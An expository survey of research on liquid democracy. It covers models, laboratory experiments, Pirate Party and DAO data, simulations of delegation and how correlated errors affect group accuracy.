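When about half of the non-experts delegate, the benefit is gone. In a group of fifteen with three experts and the same competences, the best rate of delegation is even lower, at 16%, and it raises accuracy only from 83.2% to 84.3%. Delegating too much is also riskier in this group, since the largest possible loss is more than six times the largest possible gain.

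Delegation should be rare in these examples because the expert is only moderately better than the others. If the expert's competence is 0.9 instead of 0.7, the group of five is right 78.6% of the time by direct voting, while the expert alone is right 90% of the time. The group should then let the expert decide rather than delegate sparingly.

### Abstention as an alternative

Voters who know little can also abstain instead of delegating. Like delegation, abstention gives better-informed voters more influence, but each of them still has only one vote. Mooers and colleagues call voting with optional abstention "Direct Democracy", so the comparison in their title is between delegation and that system, not between delegation and direct voting in which everyone votes.

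Abstention doesn't always help. In a group of three where the expert has competence 0.7 and the other two tend to be nearly as good, averaging 0.65, direct voting is right 74% of the time. For the distribution that Mooers and colleagues use, the expert decides alone in the only equilibrium with any abstention, and accuracy falls to 70%.

When abstention helps, people can use it more often than delegation. In the groups of five and fifteen, 40% of non-experts abstain in the best equilibrium. Accuracy is then 72.4% in the group of five, slightly below the best result with delegation, and 84.9% in the group of fifteen, slightly above it. Abstention also leaves more room for mistakes, since in the larger group the range of thresholds that improve on direct voting is twice as wide as with delegation.

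### Good and bad equilibria

The theorem guarantees that a good equilibrium exists, but voters may end up in a different one. In the group of five, it is also an equilibrium for all four non-experts to delegate to the expert, even though this is less accurate than direct voting. The expert then holds all five votes, so a non-expert who took one back would not change the outcome.

*Information Aggregation with Delegation of Votes* (Dhillon, Kotsialou and colleagues, 2023) finds the same pattern in a broader model. Some voters want the correct option to win, and others are partisans who support one option whatever the facts. When everyone knows each voter's preferences and how well informed each voter is, the best equilibrium with delegation is more accurate than the best one without it. But delegation also creates equilibria that are worse than the best ones without it.

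The efficient equilibrium and the bad ones differ in how many votes each final voter holds. In groups of equally competent non-experts and better-informed experts, the efficient equilibrium leaves some people's information unused but gives the final voters weights close to ideal for their competence. In the bad equilibria, too many votes go to a small set of people. To reach the efficient equilibrium, voters must coordinate on who delegates to whom, and Dhillon and colleagues show that when coordination fails, voters can have a reason to delegate much more than is efficient.

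They also find that coordination is easy when at least one truth-seeking voter is sufficiently well informed, because voters can then find the efficient equilibrium by elimination. They first discard every strategy that is never better than some alternative and sometimes worse, and then repeat the step, assuming everyone else has done the same. Two rounds are enough. The same procedure does not lead to a single outcome when people can only vote or abstain.

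If voters can't tell who is a partisan, some will delegate to partisans by mistake. Dhillon and colleagues prove that, even then, the best equilibrium with delegation is at least as good as the best one without it, provided weakly dominated strategies are excluded. Voters in their model may abstain as well as delegate, so allowing delegation only adds an option. In the model of Mooers and colleagues, each group is allowed either delegation or abstention, but not both, which is why abstention sometimes does better there.

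### When voting takes effort

These models assume that voting takes no effort. In *On Rational Delegations in Liquid Democracy* (2019), Bloembergen, Grossi and Lackner study voters on a network for whom voting well takes effort but delegating does not. According to Dhillon and colleagues, the paper shows that equilibria exist and examines the average accuracy that voters achieve in them. When voting takes effort, people may delegate to avoid it rather than to improve the decision, even if the delegate is no better informed than they are.

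Mooers and colleagues examine a related case with three voters, in which each of the two non-experts can pay to become as well informed as the expert. Delegation lets them rely on the expert and save that expense, but the group then has less information. In some examples, the harm from extra mistakes outweighs the savings.

Armstrong and Larson (2021) get a more favourable result by having people delegate one after another, each seeing what the others have done. A voter delegates only if this makes the group more accurate, so accuracy can never fall. But Dhillon and colleagues report that when Armstrong and Larson used machine-learning classifiers as the voters, even the best delegations did not improve accuracy significantly.

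### An experiment with known competences

Mooers and colleagues ran experiments to test whether people find the good equilibrium. For the first, they recruited 300 people, mostly undergraduates at Columbia University and Barnard College, who took part over Zoom. In each round, a computer hid a prize in a green or a purple box. Each participant received a message naming one of the colours and was told the probability that the message was correct, which was 70% for experts and a random figure between 50% and 70% for everyone else. The group won if it chose the right box.

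As in the worked example, groups had either five people with one expert or fifteen people with three. The computer picked new experts every round. Non-experts could delegate in some sessions and abstain in others, while experts had to vote. After each round, participants learned where the prize was and how many votes each box had received. Sessions lasted about 90 minutes, and participants earned $25.50 on average, including $5 for showing up.

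Half of the participants took part in a first version of the experiment, in which those who delegated or abstained never said how they would have voted, so Mooers and colleagues had to simulate direct voting. In the second version, with the other half, delegators and abstainers also had to choose a box because the computer could require everybody to vote. Each version produced 240 decisions by groups of five and 120 by groups of fifteen under each rule.

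| Group | Option | Predicted use by non-experts | Observed use | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five | Delegation | 21.5% | 2 to 3.5 times the prediction | 73.1% |
| Five | Abstention | 40% | Close to the prediction | 72.4% |
| Fifteen | Delegation | 16% | 2 to 3.5 times the prediction | 84.3% |
| Fifteen | Abstention | 40% | Close to the prediction | 84.9% |

At those ratios, between 43% and 75% of non-experts delegated in groups of five, and between 32% and 57% in groups of fifteen. Participants delegated less when their message was more reliable. But even those whose message was at least 65% reliable delegated 37% of the time in groups of five, while people in the same position abstained only 9% of the time.

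Delegation was less accurate than direct voting in three of the four comparisons (two group sizes in each of two versions of the experiment). Abstention was as accurate as direct voting or slightly more so in all four. None of these differences was statistically significant, which is unsurprising because the predicted differences are tiny. In a group of five, even universal delegation would reduce accuracy by less than two percentage points, and it would take thousands of decisions to distinguish such a loss from chance.

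To get more from their data, Mooers and colleagues used resampling to replay the experiment 100,000 times, each time forming new groups from participants drawn at random from the original sample. In each replay, they counted which of two rules was right more often on the decisions where the two disagreed. Direct voting beat delegation in 70% of the replays for groups of five and 67% for groups of fifteen.

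The paper's introduction describes this result as direct voting being right more than two-thirds of the time when the rules disagree, which makes the advantage sound much larger than it is. In the most common result for groups of five, direct voting was right in about 54% of the disagreements and delegation in 46%. The rules disagreed on about a quarter of decisions, so delegation lowered accuracy by about two percentage points overall. For groups of five, direct voting won 85% of the replays in the first version of the experiment but only 55% in the second.

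### An experiment with moving dots

Stating competences as percentages may itself encourage delegation, because someone who reads "55%" next to "70% for an expert" will compare the two numbers and forget about the rest of the group. Outside the laboratory, people have only a vague sense of how reliable they and the experts are. Mooers and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment without stated probabilities, using a task that vision researchers have studied for decades.

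Participants saw 300 dots on a screen for one second. A few moved together to the left or right, and the rest moved at random. Participants had to say which way the few were moving. In groups of five and fifteen, 5% of the dots (15) moved together. In a group of 125, 3% (nine) did.

Mooers and colleagues recruited 550 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Half of them could delegate instead of voting, and the other half could abstain. Each half was split into twelve groups of five, six of fifteen and one of 125. Participants first did 120 training tasks of increasing difficulty and learned what fraction they had got right in each block of 20. They then did 120 more, and after each answer chose whether to vote or to delegate or abstain, depending on which half they were in. A delegated vote went to a random member of the most accurate fifth of the group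 over the last 40 tasks. The experiment took about 20 minutes and paid $4.92 on average, partly for a participant's own correct answers and partly for the group's.

People again delegated more than they abstained, more than twice as often in groups of five and 60% more often in groups of fifteen. Mooers and colleagues do not call this over-delegation because they could not calculate an ideal rate without knowing what participants believed about one another. Accuracy rose from about 65% in groups of five to between 90% and 95% in the group of 125, and direct voting was more accurate than voting with either delegation or abstention.

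The replays give clearer results than in the first experiment:

| Experiment | Group size | Replays in which direct voting beat delegation | Replays in which direct voting beat abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes | 5 | 70% | 44% |
| Boxes | 15 | 67% | 31% |
| Dots | 5 | 87% | 58% |
| Dots | 15 | 97% | 69% |
| Dots | 125 | 95% | 48% |

The evidence against delegation is strongest in the groups of fifteen that watched dots. The last row rests on a single group for each rule, so its percentages are less reliable than they look. The losses were again small. In groups of five, delegation was right in about 46% of its disagreements with direct voting, and the two disagreed on at most a quarter of decisions, so the loss was again about two percentage points. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025), a review of the research, puts delegation "quite far behind" in both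 experiments, which overstates a gap of this size.

### Why people delegated so much

Participants in the second experiment estimated their own accuracy well but overestimated that of the experts. When 5% of the dots moved together, they thought on average that they had been right 58% of the time, and the true figure was 59%. They thought the experts were right 71% of the time, but the true figure was 63%. Experts were people who had done well on the last 40 tasks, and part of that success was luck, which did not carry over to the next task.

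This mistake is large enough to turn a good decision into a bad one. Non-experts were right 58% of the time. If a group of five had four such non-experts and an expert who really was right 71% of the time, the expert alone would be more accurate than direct voting, by 71% to 69%. If the expert were right 63% of the time, direct voting would be more accurate, by 67% to 63%.

Overrating the experts can't be the whole explanation. In the first experiment, participants knew the experts' competence exactly and still delegated too much. In the second, people with the same beliefs were much more likely to delegate than to abstain.

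Mooers and colleagues consider whether people avoid abstaining because it looks cowardly. If so, abstention should have been too rare in the first experiment, and it wasn't. They also consider whether participants delegated because they feared that too many ill-informed people were voting. In that case, learning that many others had delegated in the last round should have made them delegate less, but there was very little sign of this.

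They think it more likely that people overlook how much information the group loses when many votes follow one person's judgement. A participant may not notice this loss, or may think only about the expert and themselves. If those two were the only voters, delegating to the expert would always be right. When participants can abstain, they immediately wonder who will decide instead, and so think of the rest of the group. The high rate of delegation among well-informed participants fits this explanation, but neither experiment tested it directly. People do not always abstain the right amount either. In a similar experiment, Morton and Tyran (2011) found too much abstention.

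### Groups whose members know each other

In both experiments the organisers identified the experts, but in most real groups members have to work out for themselves who is well informed. *Liquid Democracy in Practice* (2022), by Revel, Halpern, Berinsky and Jadbabaie, reported first results on this from a pilot study. Berinsky and colleagues followed with the full study, which consisted of six experiments between March and November 2022. The 168 participants were in groups of 14 to 50 people who already knew one another, in places such as classrooms and company workshops.

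Participants were given a series of topics, each with eight yes-or-no questions. For one topic they had to recognise which country a landmark was in, and for another they had to predict the results of upcoming football matches. Before seeing the questions, each person chose either to answer them or to delegate the whole topic to a named member of the group, who could delegate in turn. At the end, everyone also answered the questions they had delegated, so Berinsky and colleagues could compare delegation with direct voting using the same people and questions. They did not offer payment for correct answers.

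People delegated in 505 of 1,096 cases (46%), and the rate varied by topic from 22% to 80%. Less competent people delegated more often. Berinsky and colleagues fitted a curve to the data in which the delegation rate falls from about 60% at a competence of 0.43, the average of the least competent group, to about 36% at 0.88, the average of the most competent group.

Votes also tended to go to more competent people, but the tendency was modest. The rank correlation between competence and the tendency to attract delegations was 0.17, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Many people delegated to somebody less competent than themselves, which several of the theorems rule out, but on the whole delegators did better than choosing at random.

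Berinsky and colleagues found a high concentration of votes in only one of 32 cases, in which one person received more than half of them. Typically, the number of people who together held half of the votes was about the square root of the group's size, or seven people in a group of 50. Only four delegation cycles occurred, each between two people who had delegated to each other.

Berinsky and colleagues conclude that delegation was "overall more likely to pinpoint the truth" than direct voting, but Mooers and colleagues point out that the difference was not statistically significant. The comparison has little statistical power because the same delegations applied to all eight questions on a topic, leaving only 32 separate patterns of delegation. The study gives better evidence about whom people choose than about whether their choices make the group more accurate.

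### Why the studies point in different directions

The rate of delegation does not explain the difference. People delegated nearly half the time among acquaintances, which is within the range that Mooers and colleagues observed in groups of five with boxes.

In those groups of five, only one person could receive votes, so two delegations were enough to let the expert decide the outcome alone. In the study by Berinsky and colleagues, anyone could receive votes. This difference explains some of the contrast, but it can't explain the result in the group of 125, which had 25 experts. If half of the 100 non-experts there had delegated, each expert would have held about three votes. Votes would then have been spread more evenly than they were among acquaintances, yet delegation still appeared to do worse than direct voting.

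The gap in competence is a better explanation for that group. Its experts were right 59% of the time and the others 55.5%. If 50 non-experts delegate, regardless of their own accuracy, and all errors are independent, the expected number of correct votes rises only from 70.25 to 72, while the standard deviation rises from about 5.5 to 8.9. The group's accuracy falls from 92% to 86% by the normal approximation. If the experts had been right 70% of the time, as participants believed, and the others 55%, the same delegations would have raised the group's accuracy from about 97% to 98%.

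Among the acquaintances, by contrast, competence varied widely. The least competent sixth averaged 0.43, worse than a coin toss, and the most competent sixth averaged 0.88. Moving a vote from the first group to the second makes it about twice as likely to be correct, so even a weak tendency to choose better-informed delegates can do some good. Low accuracy also made the acquaintances more likely to delegate. Among those watching dots, accuracy hardly affected whether people delegated, so delegation removed good judgements about as often as poor ones.

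The studies differ in other ways that could matter, including payment and whether people saw the question before deciding to delegate. An experiment that varied only the competence gap, with the same people and the same delegation rule, would show how much of the difference that gap explains.

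## How concentrated delegated votes are in real organisations

In the experiments among acquaintances, one person collected most of the votes in only one of 32 cases. But those groups had at most 50 members and tried delegation briefly, whereas thousands of members of the German Pirate Party could delegate their votes for years. *The Fluid Mechanics of Liquid Democracy* (Gölz, Kahng and colleagues, 2018) quotes an article in the magazine Der Spiegel about one member who held no party office but whose "vote was like a decree".

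Martin Haase, a professor of linguistics, held more delegations than anyone else on the party's national platform. Deseriis (2022), in *Is Liquid Democracy Compatible with Representative Democracy?*, puts the number at about 150, some covering every subject and others only certain policy areas. About 3,600 members had registered on the platform by 2010–11, so Haase held roughly 4% of the votes that members could have cast.

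Leading delegates had a much larger share of the votes actually cast. Deseriis, drawing on a thesis by Sebastian Jabbusch, reports that the top five delegates cast about a third of all votes in 2010. Direct participation then declined, and in 2011 the leading delegates could cast up to half. Only 673 members, fewer than one in five, had ever delegated. Low turnout contributed to the concentration because a delegated vote counts whenever the delegate takes part, while a member who neither votes nor delegates adds nothing to the total.

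The platform's results did not bind the party, whose conventions made the final decisions. But delegations also counted towards the minimum support a proposal needed to go to a vote, so the leading delegates influenced the agenda as well as the results. Members could withdraw a delegation at any time, and Haase recalled losing a significant number of delegations at least twice after unpopular decisions.

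The people Deseriis interviewed agreed that motions drafted on the platform were better on average than other motions. This is some evidence about quality, but several interviewees had promoted the platform or held many delegations on it, and the difference could be due to collaborative drafting rather than delegation.

### Whether heavily weighted voters changed the results

Kling, Kunegis and colleagues (2015), in *Voting Behaviour and Power in Online Democracy*, analysed the platform's records from August 2010 to November 2013, which cover 13,836 users, 14,964 delegations and 499,009 votes on 6,517 proposals. Most voters held no delegations, and only 38 ever held more than 100. Delegations became more unequally distributed over the period. Mutual delegations became rarer, which Kling and colleagues interpret as a shift from small groups of people who trusted one another to a network centred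 on a few heavily weighted voters.

The median delegate voted 64 times, compared with 42 for the median delegator and eight for the median voter overall. Shared opinions seem to have mattered less than activity in the choice of delegate. Before one voter delegated to another, the two had voted the same way 61% of the time, compared with 51% for two voters chosen at random. These figures don't show whether delegates were better informed.

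To estimate the effect of delegation, Kling and colleagues removed all delegated votes from the counts. The result stayed the same in 84.9% of cases. If that share applies to all the proposals, about 980 results would have changed. This recount compares delegation with abstention, not with direct voting as defined here, because it leaves out members who had delegated instead of having them vote personally.

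Kling and colleagues also counted how often heavily weighted voters could have decided a result and how often they actually reversed one. On average, these voters reversed the result in about a third of the cases where they could have decided it. The researchers conclude that these voters used their power wisely.

This is less impressive when compared with a coin toss. When one person's votes are decisive, one of their two choices, "yes" or "no", will reverse the result that the others would have reached, so someone voting at random would reverse it half the time. A third is lower than that, so powerful voters did tend to side with the others. Whether this was wise depends on whether the others were right, because a delegate who overrules a mistaken majority improves the decision.

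Holding many votes may also have changed how people voted. Kling and colleagues estimate that a voter with a single vote approved a proposal 69% of the time, and one with 100 votes did so 76% of the time. Proposals typically needed two-thirds support, so a "no" from someone with a very large number of votes could make failure almost certain. Kling and colleagues suggest that social pressure made such voters reluctant to block proposals. The models discussed earlier assume that a voter's competence doesn't depend on how many votes they hold. If social pressure affects judgement, concentration could affect accuracy in a way that these models leave out.

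### Delegations held and votes cast

The number of delegations someone has received can overstate how many votes they will cast. On LiquidFeedback, members' delegations apply by default, but voting personally suspends them for that vote. *Delegations as Adaptive Representation Patterns* (Grossi and Nitsche, 2026) therefore distinguishes between a delegate's potential weight, which assumes that nobody else votes, and the number of votes the delegate is expected to cast.

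They assume for simplicity that every member votes with probability 1/2, independently of the others. A vote that is d delegations away from a delegate reaches that person only if all d people along the way, starting with the original voter, fail to vote. This happens with probability (1/2)ᵈ, so a delegate who votes can expect to cast

1 + Σ(1/2)ᵈ votes, summed over everyone who delegates to that person directly or through others.

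Someone at the end of a single chain of 10,000 delegators could cast up to 10,001 votes but can expect to cast only about two. If all 10,000 delegate directly to that person, the expected number is 5,001. Long chains therefore add much less to concentration than a static picture of the network suggests, while large numbers of direct delegations still add a lot.

The size of the reduction depends on turnout. If each member votes directly with probability v, the term (1/2)ᵈ becomes (1 − v)ᵈ. With 150 direct delegations, a delegate would cast about 76 votes on average if half the members voted directly, but 136 if only a tenth did. The long chain would contribute about ten votes instead of two. The lower turnout is probably closer to the Pirate Party's experience, since its median voter voted only eight times in more than three years. Nitsche is one of LiquidFeedback's developers, and the model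 describes how that software works, so it does not apply to a system in which members who delegate cannot vote directly.

### The equivalent number of equal voters

The effect of concentration is easier to grasp as a number of people. If k voters share n votes equally, each has weight n/k, and the sum of the squared weights is k × (n/k)² = n²/k. Solving for k gives

k = n²/Σw².

This is the number of equally weighted voters who would produce the same spread in the number of correct votes as the actual weights do, provided that everyone is equally competent and errs independently. In the earlier example of 1,000 voters, the 100 final voters count as 100 equal voters if they share the votes evenly, but as only about 12 if ten of them hold 91 votes each.

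Kling and colleagues summarise the distribution of weights in the Pirate Party by a power law with an exponent of 1.38. This is consistent with their finding that a few people held very large weights, but it isn't enough to calculate k, because the sum of squares depends mainly on the exact sizes of those few weights.

The share held by the top five delegates does give an upper limit on k. Suppose that their third of the votes in 2010 was also their share in a single vote. The sum of their squared weights is smallest if each had a weight of n/15, which gives 5 × (n/15)² = n²/45. Other voters can only add to that sum, so k is at most 45, however many of them there were. If five delegates cast half of the votes, as may have happened in 2011, the limit is 20.

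The normal approximation then gives the probability of a correct decision at two assumed levels of competence:

| Situation | Equivalent equal voters | Accuracy at competence 0.55 | Accuracy at competence 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five delegates cast half of the votes | at most 20 | at most 67% | at most 82% |
| Five delegates cast a third of the votes | at most 45 | at most 75% | at most 91% |
| 77 people cast one vote each | 77 | 81% | 96% |
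| 1,000 people cast one vote each | 1,000 | 99.9% | practically 100% |

The third row uses the average number of votes per proposal in the Pirate Party data (499,009 ÷ 6,517). The effect of delegation on accuracy depends on how many members would vote if they couldn't delegate. If 77 people would vote, delegation that concentrated the votes to the equivalent of 45 people would need to raise average competence from 0.55 to about 0.565 to match the accuracy of direct voting. If 1,000 people would vote, it would need to raise average competence to about 0.71.

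The table assumes a level of competence because nobody has measured it for these voters. Most of the proposals concerned what the party should support, so there is no agreed correct answer to score the results against. The Pirate Party data therefore show that votes were concentrated, and they can be used to calculate how that would affect accuracy under stated assumptions. They do not show that the party made more mistakes than it would have made by direct voting. Data from one organisation also cannot test the condition for safe delegation that the largest weight, as a share of the votes, shrinks towards zero as the electorate grows.

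### Ownership and delegation in blockchain organisations

DAOs offer much more data, but their members usually start with unequal numbers of votes. A typical DAO issues tokens that people can buy and sell, and each token carries a vote. Someone who owns a tenth of the tokens can cast a tenth of the votes even if nobody delegates.

*What Happens When Anyone Can Be Your Representative?* (Hall and Miyazaki, 2024) covers more than 250,000 voters and 1,700 proposals in 18 DAOs. On average, holders delegated 17% of the voting tokens, and the most popular delegates received a substantial share of these. Small holders were more likely to delegate than large ones, and people who voted more often received more delegations. Participation was low among both voters and delegates.

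Li and Pournaras (2026) state in *Resilient Liquid Democracy* that a small subset of delegates controls the vast majority of voting power in DAOs, and they cite two studies. In *Analyzing Voting Power in Decentralized Governance*, Fritsch, Müller and Wattenhofer (2022) examined token holders, delegates and votes in three prominent systems, including those of Compound, a lending service, and Uniswap, an exchange. Schmid and Shestakov (2024) did similar work on the blockchain projects Gitcoin and Internet Computer. Hall and Miyazaki found that holders delegated only 17% of tokens on average, so the statement can't be true of all tokens in a typical DAO unless the delegates also own a great many themselves. It may instead apply to particular DAOs, or only to the tokens that people use to vote.

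Other research finds concentration that has little to do with delegation. *Unpacking How Decentralized Autonomous Organizations (DAOs) Work in Practice* (2023) covers ten DAOs and finds that voting power was highly unequal in almost all of them. In many, richer token holders were also more likely to vote. Voting power was most evenly spread in Proof of Humanity, which gives each person one vote regardless of wealth.

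Kitzler, Balietti and colleagues (2023) found in *The Governance of Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* that contributors, the people with a vested interest in a project, held enough votes on average to control decisions in at least 7.5% of DAOs. In 20%, they had decided at least one proposal by themselves. Token ownership also shifted shortly before the vote on 1,202 of 8,116 proposals. Buying tokens can change who holds the votes without anybody delegating. *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2026) examines 48 DAOs open to anyone who buys or earns tokens, and compares their tokens to classes of company shares with different voting rights.

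When ownership is unequal, delegation can make voting power either more or less concentrated. Suppose that one person owns 300 tokens and 700 others own one each. The large holder always votes, but only 70 of the small holders do. The other 630 can stay away, vote or delegate:

| What the other 630 small holders do | Large holder's share of votes cast | Equivalent equal voters |
|---|---|---|
| Stay away | 81% | 1.5 |
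| Vote personally | 30% | 11.0 |
| Delegate evenly to seven active small holders | 30% | 6.8 |
| Delegate to the large holder | 93% | 1.2 |

If the 630 would not otherwise vote, delegating to other small holders takes the majority away from the large holder and spreads the votes more widely. Compared with a vote in which everyone took part directly, the same delegations concentrate the votes. Separating these effects requires the weights before and after delegation and an estimate of who would have voted without it, not just a count of the top delegates' votes.

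Hall and Miyazaki find that few people vote and that small holders delegate more, which makes the favourable case plausible. They also estimate that online hubs for coordinating delegation significantly increased both delegation and overall voting. In *Liquid democracy in the wild*, Hall concludes that low participation is a more basic obstacle than excessive delegation. That may be right for DAOs, but higher turnout may not make their decisions more accurate if the extra votes are cast through a few delegates, because this adds few separate judgements.

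### Simulated delegation with real ballots

Li and Pournaras instead simulated delegation among people whose own votes were known. Their main data come from a vote in the Swiss town of Aarau on how to spend part of the public budget. About 1,700 residents cast valid ballots by distributing points among local projects, and 222 of them also completed surveys. Li and Pournaras repeated the analysis on twenty budget votes in Warsaw, Amsterdam and Budapest, with 6,000 to 96,000 voters each, and on a survey of 60,000 American adults about 34 policy questions.

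Nobody delegated in any of these votes. In the simulation, the half of voters with the lowest estimated expertise did not vote, and some or all of them delegated to the most expert 10%. In the Aarau simulation, voters were more likely to choose a delegate from their own district with a similar age and political views. The measure of expertise in Aarau combined confidence about local politics with ties to the town. In the other cities it was the number of projects a voter had approved, and in the American survey it was knowledge of which party controlled each house of Congress.

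"Accuracy" in this study means agreement with the result there would have been if everybody had voted personally. For the budget votes, it is the share of all pairs of projects for which the two results agree on the winner. Direct voting with full turnout therefore always scores 1, and delegation cannot score higher. If a well-informed delegate corrected a mistake made by most voters, the score would fall. The study measures how well delegation represents people who would otherwise abstain, not whether it helps a group find a correct answer.

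The changes in the following table are relative to the score when the less expert half abstain. For the twenty city votes, the table gives medians, with the full range in brackets. "Equal Shares" is a counting rule designed to divide the budget fairly among groups of voters, while the "greedy" rule funds projects in order of total support until the money runs out.

| Votes | Counting rule | Score with half abstaining | Change if delegates vote their own preferences | Change if delegates represent those who chose them |
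|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aarau | Equal Shares | 0.847 | −3% | +7% |
| Aarau | Greedy | 0.811 | −10% | −6% |
| Twenty city votes | Equal Shares | 0.75 to 0.97 | 0% (−14% to +3%) | −5% (−23% to +6%) |
| Twenty city votes | Greedy | 0.85 to 1.00 | 0% (−28% to +7%) | +2% (−1% to +14%) |
| American survey | Majority | 0.971 | −3% | 0% |

When delegates voted their own preferences, the outcome was usually no better than if the people they represented had abstained, and sometimes it was worse. In Aarau, the half who abstained had an average age of 43, about ten years younger than the others. Without their votes, a free clothes exchange and a boule project lost their funding. The expert delegates were older and gave these projects few points, so delegating more votes to them did not restore the funding.

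Both projects returned when each delegate instead cast the average ballot of everyone in the delegate's group. This produced the 7% improvement in the table, but averaging works well only when voters distribute points. In most of the other cases, Li and Pournaras had delegates support a project only if at least half of their group did. Voters in the city elections approved few projects each, so projects rarely reached that threshold, and many delegates' ballots supported too few projects.

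The delegates who voted their own preferences most closely match the theorems' model of liquid democracy. Their poor results don't contradict the finding that better-informed delegates can improve accuracy, because delegates and delegators in Aarau differed mainly in what they wanted, and no choice of projects was correct for everyone.

#### Hiding delegations until the vote closes

Li and Pournaras also simulated what happens when people can see how many delegations each delegate has already received. They multiplied the probability of choosing a delegate with c delegations by (1 + c)ʰ, where h is the strength of herding, and then rescaled the probabilities to add up to 1. In Aarau, the largest delegate received 14% of the first-choice delegations without herding and 64% at h = 1.5. In a simulation with 150 voters where delegates could delegate in turn, the equivalent number of equal voters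 fell from about ten without herding to about one with it.

One proposed remedy is to encrypt all delegations until voting closes and then publish them, so that anybody can check the count. A committee holds the pieces of each decryption key, and nobody can open a ballot early unless enough members collude. Voters can also replace a ballot before the deadline, which makes it harder for someone else to buy or dictate their choice. Each voter ranks several delegates and may add a personal ballot that counts if none of them votes.

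The fallback vote protects against delegates who don't turn up. Li and Pournaras cite evidence that delegates in 18 DAOs voted on only about a third of proposals. When the simulation removed the 30% of delegates with the most votes, the twenty city elections lost 26% of all votes if people had named a single delegate. With ranked delegates and a fallback vote from everyone, they lost 3%. The 3% follows directly from the set-up, because delegates are 10% of the voters and 30% of them fail. But the fallback asks people to form their own opinion, so delegation saves them less time.

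The benefit of secrecy is less certain. Li and Pournaras assume that hiding the counts reduces herding to zero, though they acknowledge that campaigning could leave some in place. Voters may also choose the same well-known person independently. The simulated collapse to a single delegate requires strong herding, and nobody has measured h, how strongly people follow already popular delegates. Estimates of h for other online networks range from about 0 to 1.5, and most are below 1. Li and Pournaras suggest estimating it for delegation from DAOs' public records of when each delegation took place.

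## What happens when voters' errors are correlated

A hundred delegates with ten votes each count as a hundred equal voters only if they err independently. If they all rely on the same audit and the audit is wrong, most of them may make the same mistake. Nearly all the theorems about delegation assume independent errors. Berinsky and colleagues, for example, can bound the variance by the sum of the squared weights only because they treat the final voters as independent.

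### How voters come to err together

Voters' errors can be correlated even if the voters don't influence one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists three kinds of common cause: shared evidence, such as a witness's report; shared ways of thinking, such as a common method; and conditions unrelated to the question, such as heat or noise, that affect everybody's judgement. The correlation is usually positive. If jurors rely on the same witness and one of them reaches the right verdict, the witness was probably honest, so the other jurors are more likely to be right too.

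The usual measure is the covariance of two voters, which is the probability that both are right minus the product of their competences. Two independent voters of competence 0.6 are both right 36% of the time, so their covariance is 0. If they always vote alike, they are both right 60% of the time, and their covariance is 0.24. With delegation, the number of correct votes has

variance Σwᵢ²pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + Σwᵢwⱼcᵢⱼ,

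where the second sum covers every ordered pair of different final voters i and j, and cᵢⱼ is their covariance. Spreading the votes over more people shrinks the first sum but not necessarily the second. If every pair has the same positive covariance c, the second sum approaches cn² as the number of final voters grows. The standard deviation then stays near √c × n, in proportion to the whole electorate, however thinly the votes are spread.

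### Jury theorems for dependent voters

Krishna Ladha showed in 1992 that a large group voting directly is still almost certain to be right if the average covariance between its members' votes is small enough. *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* (Pivato, 2017) extends this result to many other voting rules. For a majority vote, the result follows from the variance of the share of correct votes, which is roughly the voters' average variance divided by the number of voters, plus their average covariance. If the average covariance tends to zero as the group grows, the share settles at the average competence, as it does for independent voters.

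If people's errors are correlated only with those of their acquaintances, this condition holds as long as the average number of acquaintances grows more slowly than the population. A few people can have very many acquaintances without violating the condition, because they appear in only a small fraction of all pairs of people. Pivato also shows that, in a simple model where people average one another's opinions, discussion before the vote does no harm as long as nobody's total influence on the others exceeds a fixed limit.

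But these averages give every voter the same weight. If voters delegate to a small, well-known group, pairs of people who hardly matter under direct voting can cast most of the votes. The relevant average then weights each pair by the number of votes the two people cast, and it can stay large even when the ordinary average tends to zero.

Well-connected people can also make a group less accurate without holding any delegated votes. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (Braha and de Aguiar, 2026) models uninformed voters who repeatedly copy or oppose the views they encounter, and a few committed leaders who never change theirs. In simulations, votes were more correlated and majorities less accurate when the network had a few highly connected people than when most links were local.

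When everyone relies on the same evidence, the average covariance does not vanish. The older *Conditional Jury Theorem* treats voters as independent once all their common causes are held fixed. It must then assume, implausibly, that voters are more often right than wrong under every possible set of causes, even when a witness lies. *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2013) replaces this with the weaker assumption that competence varies with the circumstances and is above one half by any given amount at least as often as it is below by the same amount. Larger groups are then more accurate, but their accuracy tends to the probability that the circumstances favour the truth, plus half the probability that they are neutral. If the evidence misleads most people in one case out of ten and helps them in the rest, even a very large jury will be right only 90%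 of the time.

In another standard model, each voter copies an opinion leader's judgement with probability r and otherwise judges independently with competence p. When the leader is wrong, the followers' share of correct votes is about (1 − r)p. If this is below one half, a large group is right only when the leader is right. At p = 0.6, that happens once r exceeds 1/6. Copying a leader's vote has the same effect on the count as delegating to the leader, so the arithmetic is the same as for a star whose leaves delegate some of the time.

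In *Bridging Dependence*, Karge (2026) translates the opinion-leader model into covariances and correlation coefficients. A correlation coefficient is the covariance rescaled so that 1 means the two voters are always right or wrong together. In the simplest case, where the leader is as competent as the others, the correlation between two followers is r². At p = 0.6, a very large group is almost always right if r = 0.15 (a correlation of 0.02), but right only 60% of the time if r = 0.18 (a correlation of 0.03).

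A weak correlation between voters' errors can make a group much less accurate, but the size of the correlation alone doesn't determine how much. Braha and de Aguiar cite a 2010 result by Serguei Kaniovski that groups with the same competences and the same pairwise correlations can differ greatly in accuracy.

### Why correlation can favour delegation

In the original star, where the leaves had competence 2/3 and the centre 4/5, delegation lowered accuracy by 20 points because direct voting was almost always right. Suppose instead that the leaves share evidence that is sound three times out of four. Each leaf is right with probability 5/6 when the evidence is sound and 1/6 when it is misleading, so its overall competence is still 2/3. A large direct vote is now right only when the evidence is sound, or 75% of the time. The centre is still right 80% of the time, so delegation raises accuracy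 by 5 points.

Correlation has lowered the accuracy of direct voting without changing any individual's competence. It can't affect a decision made by one person, because there is no second voter. Adding independent voters would eventually make direct voting more accurate than any fallible delegate, but adding voters who share the same evidence may never do so.

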